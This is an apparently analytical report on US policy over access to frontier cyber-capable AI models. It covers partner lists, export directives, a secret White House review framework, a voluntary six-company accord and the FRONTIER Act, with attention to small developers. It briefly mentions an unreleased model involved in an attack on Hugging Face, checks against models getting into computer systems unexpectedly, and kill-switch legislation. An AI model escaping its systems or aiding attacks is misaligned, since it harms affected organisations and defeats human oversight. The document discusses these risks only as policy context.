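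The government is also a customer. Since 30 November, American public-sector security teams have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 on a version of Amazon's cloud built for government work. They use the same verification programme as companies, so a federal agency must meet Anthropic's requirements to get the model. Other government officials, meanwhile, help Anthropic judge applicants for the top tier.

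Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that Booz Allen, a large government contractor and Glasswing member, had one analyst use Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in twelve days. Booz Allen estimates that a larger team would otherwise have needed several months. Anthropic chose the example to sell its product, but even a much smaller saving from early access would help Booz Allen underbid a small contractor for the next agency's review.

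### The case for a government role

Schneier and Lie objected to a private company choosing the partners alone. Officials have a better claim to decide, because they answer to a president whom voters can replace and Congress can question them in public.

In this case, officials used that authority with few of the usual constraints. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company without a law, a process or any oversight. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, which makes lawsuits like Legion's harder to win. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a statute with a transparent and fair process, so the two sides disagree mainly about what should limit the government's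 power.

Officials also know things that developers don't. If intelligence showed that a foreign state had broken into a particular brand of pump controller at dozens of water utilities, the government could ask a developer to admit the small company that makes the controller, which any measure based on number of users would have missed. Officials might also recognise an ordinary-looking applicant as a front for a foreign intelligence service.

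The second example is probably the more common use of secret knowledge, and it doesn't require the government to choose the partners. Officials can check names that somebody else proposes under a public standard, and object to a few. Anthropic's joint review for its highest tier might work roughly like this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar distinction in June, when he wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

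A further argument for government involvement is that officials have no commercial reason to prefer CrowdStrike to a start-up, because the government doesn't sell security software. Anthropic does, and its choice of partners affects its customers' rivals and sometimes Anthropic's own rivals.

The government also has an interest in breaking into foreign systems. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries. The NSA can lose access to foreign systems when a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used product, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered. Nothing suggests that this interest has influenced the choice of partners, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

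### Political favour and lobbying

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that the order could lead to "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, cautioned against using it for political or arbitrary punishment. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* reports both warnings.

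Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration before the June directive. The company had wanted limits on the military's use of its models, and the Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk. Trump had also told federal agencies to stop using Claude. A critic could easily see the directive as another action against the company.

The evidence that the government retaliated against Anthropic is mixed. OpenAI got on better with the administration, yet officials asked it to limit its release on the same day that Anthropic regained Mythos 5, and OpenAI began with about 20 customers, compared with Anthropic's 100. The Commerce Department also gave everything back to Anthropic within three weeks. Retaliation may have played some part, but general alarm about hacking better explains how officials treated both companies. Because the standard is unpublished, the government can't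 easily prove it was impartial, even if it was.

The advantage for companies with good connections is easier to document. Executives objected before the cut from 90 days to 30, and Jassy gave his warning before the export directive. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick during the negotiations, and Altman spoke to Lutnick two days before OpenAI's announcement. These were mostly developers defending their own products, so although the meetings show who had access to officials, they don't show that anyone lobbied to have a rival removed from a list.

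Small organisations can sometimes gain an advocate by joining together, as community banks did through the Independent Community Bankers of America. Freelance security researchers and volunteer maintainers of open-source libraries have no comparable advocate.

The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The administration might defend this by saying that the partners are defenders who get a model a little early, and that nobody is deciding which AI company or security vendor should succeed. That fairly describes the aim, but choosing them still affects competition, because partners can use a few months with a better model to win contracts.

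John Coleman, legislative counsel at the free-speech group FIRE, said of the selection criteria, "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded." The government has good reason to classify its tests of what a model can do, since an attacker might learn from them, but the qualifications for partners don't need to be secret. Anthropic already publishes the ones it uses.

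### The cost to defenders outside the list

OpenAI also argued in June that government control of access should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, companies, defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a broader release. It wants to sell its models as widely as it can, but its concern is still real for a hospital that would have used Sol to check its software in the meantime.

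David Sacks, a Trump ally and his former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models departed from the president's own strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, and Sacks called the result "concerning". One test of general ability is weak evidence about hacking ability. But his point holds for any capability that Chinese developers can match, since an American list of approved partners then delays American defenders without delaying anyone who uses a Chinese model.

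Allied governments' more immediate complaint was the loss of access. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export directive blocked it days later. When the controls ended, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that strategic partners should help set common standards for controlling such models instead of having them imposed.

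Chatham House argues that shutting out allies also weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a cross-border crisis, such as a global financial crash. American customers also benefit when a foreign company, such as a Korean phone maker or a German supplier of factory controllers, finds and fixes a flaw in its own product. Some of these companies belong near the top of the list by the measure of reach that Anthropic used in the spring, but in June the government left them off because they were foreign.

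## The unpublished federal framework and smaller AI developers

Smaller AI developers train their own models or adapt existing ones, while banks, volunteer maintainers and security firms mostly want to use models built by others. These developers complain that the government has written rules for reviewing new models but shown the rules to only some of the companies they might affect.

Section 3 of the June executive order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process for examining powerful models before release. They finished on 1 August. Two days later, the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

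### What officials showed companies

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies at the White House. The officials said they wouldn't publish it, so outsiders know its contents mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the federal framework covers only models that are closed (the developer keeps the trained parameters private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

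Suppose a forty-person company trains a closed model that only searches code for flaws. The model might beat GPT-6 Astra at that job and lose to it at everything else, and the company couldn't tell whether that makes the model state of the art. The order invites developers to ask officials whether a model is likely to qualify. But officials from several agencies share the review and no single office runs it, so a company that missed the meetings may not know whom to ask.

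Either mistake could be expensive. If the company submits a model that officials aren't concerned about, it could wait up to 30 days unnecessarily. A 30-day wait would use about 13% of its money before the model earned anything, since it spends $800,000 a month and has $6 million in the bank. If it releases a model that officials are concerned about, the Commerce Department could step in afterwards, as it did with Anthropic in June. A large developer faces the same choice but can sell its older models while it waits.

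The framework also limits access during the review. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", that the models would sit in high-security environments, and that detailed logs would record who opened them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though the word could also mean government employees. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face, which is a good reason to limit a developer's staff. But OpenAI could move its engineers to another project for a month, while a company with one model might have little other work for its engineers.

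Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. That makes the review more realistic, but developers hear about problems late. A small developer that has already spent its training budget can probably add a filter but can't afford to train the model again.

### Who was in the room

Accounts differ on how far the meetings included smaller companies. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Two days later, Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source AI companies from their conversations.

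These accounts may all be right. Axios describes several meetings, so a smaller company could have attended one and missed the detailed briefing. A company can also be smaller than Microsoft and still be worth billions of dollars.

Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. This is the best reply to the complaint about invitations, because a start-up with an ordinary chatbot may not have missed anything that applies to it. But the start-up can't confirm that without seeing the framework's definitions.

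### Does secrecy help the largest developers?

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the other signatories included Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left. The organisations argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, entrench those companies' models and enable regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee.

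The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) explains that pre-release review is a cost of doing business, and that a developer that knows what reviewers look for can plan its tests, paperwork and launch date accordingly, while one that doesn't has to guess. The letter's signatories are advocacy groups, not small developers, so the letter is better evidence that harm is plausible than that it has already happened.

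Participation is voluntary, but Semafor reports industry concern that companies without a briefing may not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Those companies would avoid the delay, but officials would not see their models before release. The framework could then miss the dangerous capabilities it is meant to catch, and the developers would have no working relationship with the officials who might later restrict them.

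Publishing the framework would narrow the gap between large and small developers but not close it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already dealt with the government over their summer releases, and Google said in July that it had given officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. These companies know from experience which official to call and how long an answer takes.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, went further, telling Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. The claim of arbitrariness is easier to support than the claim of burden, since developers can't read the rules and officials haven't clearly defined the main terms. The known burden is fairly light, at up to 30 days' access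 to a finished model. The term "licensing" also conflicts with the order's text, which rules out mandatory licences, although after the June directive developers may not feel free to refuse.

### Open-weight models

The framework leaves out open-weight models. According to Axios, it also states explicitly that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

This could help small developers. Nolan notes that companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer regulatory obstacles. A start-up that releases its model's weights doesn't have to work out whether the model is state of the art or delay its launch by a month.

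The exclusion is harder to defend on safety grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model if something goes wrong, as Anthropic did in June, but it can't recall an open one. So a review before release matters more for an open model of the same ability. Nolan points out that the exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer their unreleased models to the US government, so in practice officials have mostly given up the chance to see American and allied ones.

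Some people in the industry think the exclusion could hurt open-weight developers by pushing customers towards "government-approved" closed models. For example, a hospital choosing between two systems for summarising patient records, one built on a closed model and the other on an open one, might ask both suppliers whether the government has reviewed their model. The supplier using the closed model could say yes. The other would have to explain that the framework doesn't cover open models, and the hospital might mistake this for an excuse.

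Nobody has shown that customers are choosing this way. The government hasn't said that a completed review amounts to approval, and a buyer who can't read the framework can't tell what the reviewers checked. Many customers also choose open models because they can run them on their own machines, which they can't do with a closed model even if it has had a federal review. Any effect is likely to be strongest among banks, hospitals and public agencies, whose buyers have to justify their choices to others. A start-up that sells to programmers would probably gain more from not facing the obstacles than it would lose.

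Officials could reduce the problem by letting open-weight developers volunteer for review. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit their models, or what that would mean in practice.

### What officials could publish

The White House hasn't publicly explained why it is keeping the framework secret. The order provides for classified tests of cyber abilities and doesn't require officials to publish the rest. The strongest argument for secrecy, suggested by The Next Web, is that sophisticated adversaries would learn from a published framework what reviewers check and what they miss. Officials may also have promised developers confidentiality, because competitors who learned that a company had submitted a model would know that a launch was near.

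These are good reasons to withhold test questions, scores and the names of submitted models, but not to withhold the definition of a covered model, the submission address, the time limit, or the rules on staff access and on how officials protect a developer's secrets. The Next Web's criticism that the coalition didn't engage with the case for secrecy is a little unfair, because the coalition accepts in its letter that officials may need to withhold some portions, and asks for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details".

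In a voluntary scheme, a developer can avoid review by not volunteering, so it would not need to use a published definition to stay just below the threshold.

The NSA's director currently decides which models are covered and also sets the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations independently, while agencies keep the final decision. This would work even if the tests stayed classified. The centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. However, the extra step would take time, and a longer wait would hurt small developers most.

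Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued the administration in early September to enforce its freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't released the document, and it appears to have remained unpublished in early December.

### The accord with six companies

At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and its supporters call it "morally binding". According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it has four layers: controls on models, internal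 monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for the companies' commitments. CNA (2026), which lists SpaceX in xAI's place, reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By then they will also announce a process for checking that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

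The accord doesn't bind smaller developers, but it could still affect them if large customers or insurers began to expect the same safeguards from everyone. A company whose board consists of two founders and an investor can't easily form an independent committee, and an outside audit costs a larger share of its budget than of Google's. But because the White House has announced the milestones, a small developer can see what the large ones have promised and adopt the safeguards it can afford.

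### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace some of this with public rules. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much computing costs about $110 million. Most start-ups that train their own models will therefore never reach the threshold.

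Developers above it would fall into three tiers, with each tier adding to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
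| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether the safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, told Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The tiers mostly achieve that. A laboratory that has raised billions but has almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its model, because the higher tiers depend on revenue as well as spending. The penalties are less well matched to size, since even a developer in the lowest tier could face up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

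Unlike the White House framework, the bill covers open-weight models. Releasing a model's weights counts as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new report. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules after public comment, and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects small developers from gradually expanding regulation, but the bill would not cover a future model that reached dangerous abilities with less computing.

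Developers could remove trade secrets and security details from what they published if they described and justified the cuts. The White House could publish its own framework in the same way, but the bill would not require it to, and the voluntary reviews could continue alongside the new law.

### Start-ups that adapt other people's models

The bill is least clear about companies that adapt existing models, as many small developers do. For example, a start-up might download an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and train it further on legal documents using 10²² operations, adding 0.005% to the total. The bill counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so the adapted model appears to be a frontier model. Whether the start-up becomes a frontier developer and must publish reports depends on whether it or the original developer "trained" the model with that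 much computing. The intention is probably to cover the original developer, but the text doesn't settle the question, and the start-up could face daily penalties.

Emergency orders raise a similar problem. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and by default the order would also apply to versions modified by others. However, it would bind only the model's developer, the developer's affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. A start-up that had downloaded the weights earlier and worked alone might not be bound, even though the order applied to its version. The formal right to a quick hearing would belong to the original developer.

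Still, these procedures are much better than June's. A first order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would need written reasons and would normally be published, and the developer could challenge it in court. The bill would also make this the only way for officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though it might not stop them from using export controls for another stated reason.

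### State laws and the next Congress

The original bill would stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued on 1 December that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

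Schruers' argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for this bill. California's frontier law requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a risk framework, so a small developer would save little if Congress overrode it. Schruers' examples included conflicting rules on age verification, which states could still make under the FRONTIER Act.

Trahan has since changed her approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the revisions she outlined on 19 November would preserve stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Small developers would then have to follow both federal and state rules in any state with stronger laws. Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of November.

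Other proposals would affect smaller developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down covered systems, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026), in *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*. An open-weight developer can't do that once people have downloaded its model, so whether it could stay in business would depend on how the Act defines a covered system. Under Democrat Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and those valued at $1 billion or more would also need the approval of Congress. Small developers below that threshold would still need a charter, and investors can value a promising AI start-up at $1 billion long before it has many customers.

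None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible floor vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and the new Congress meets on 3 January, when any bill that hasn't passed has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Trump could still veto the resulting bill.
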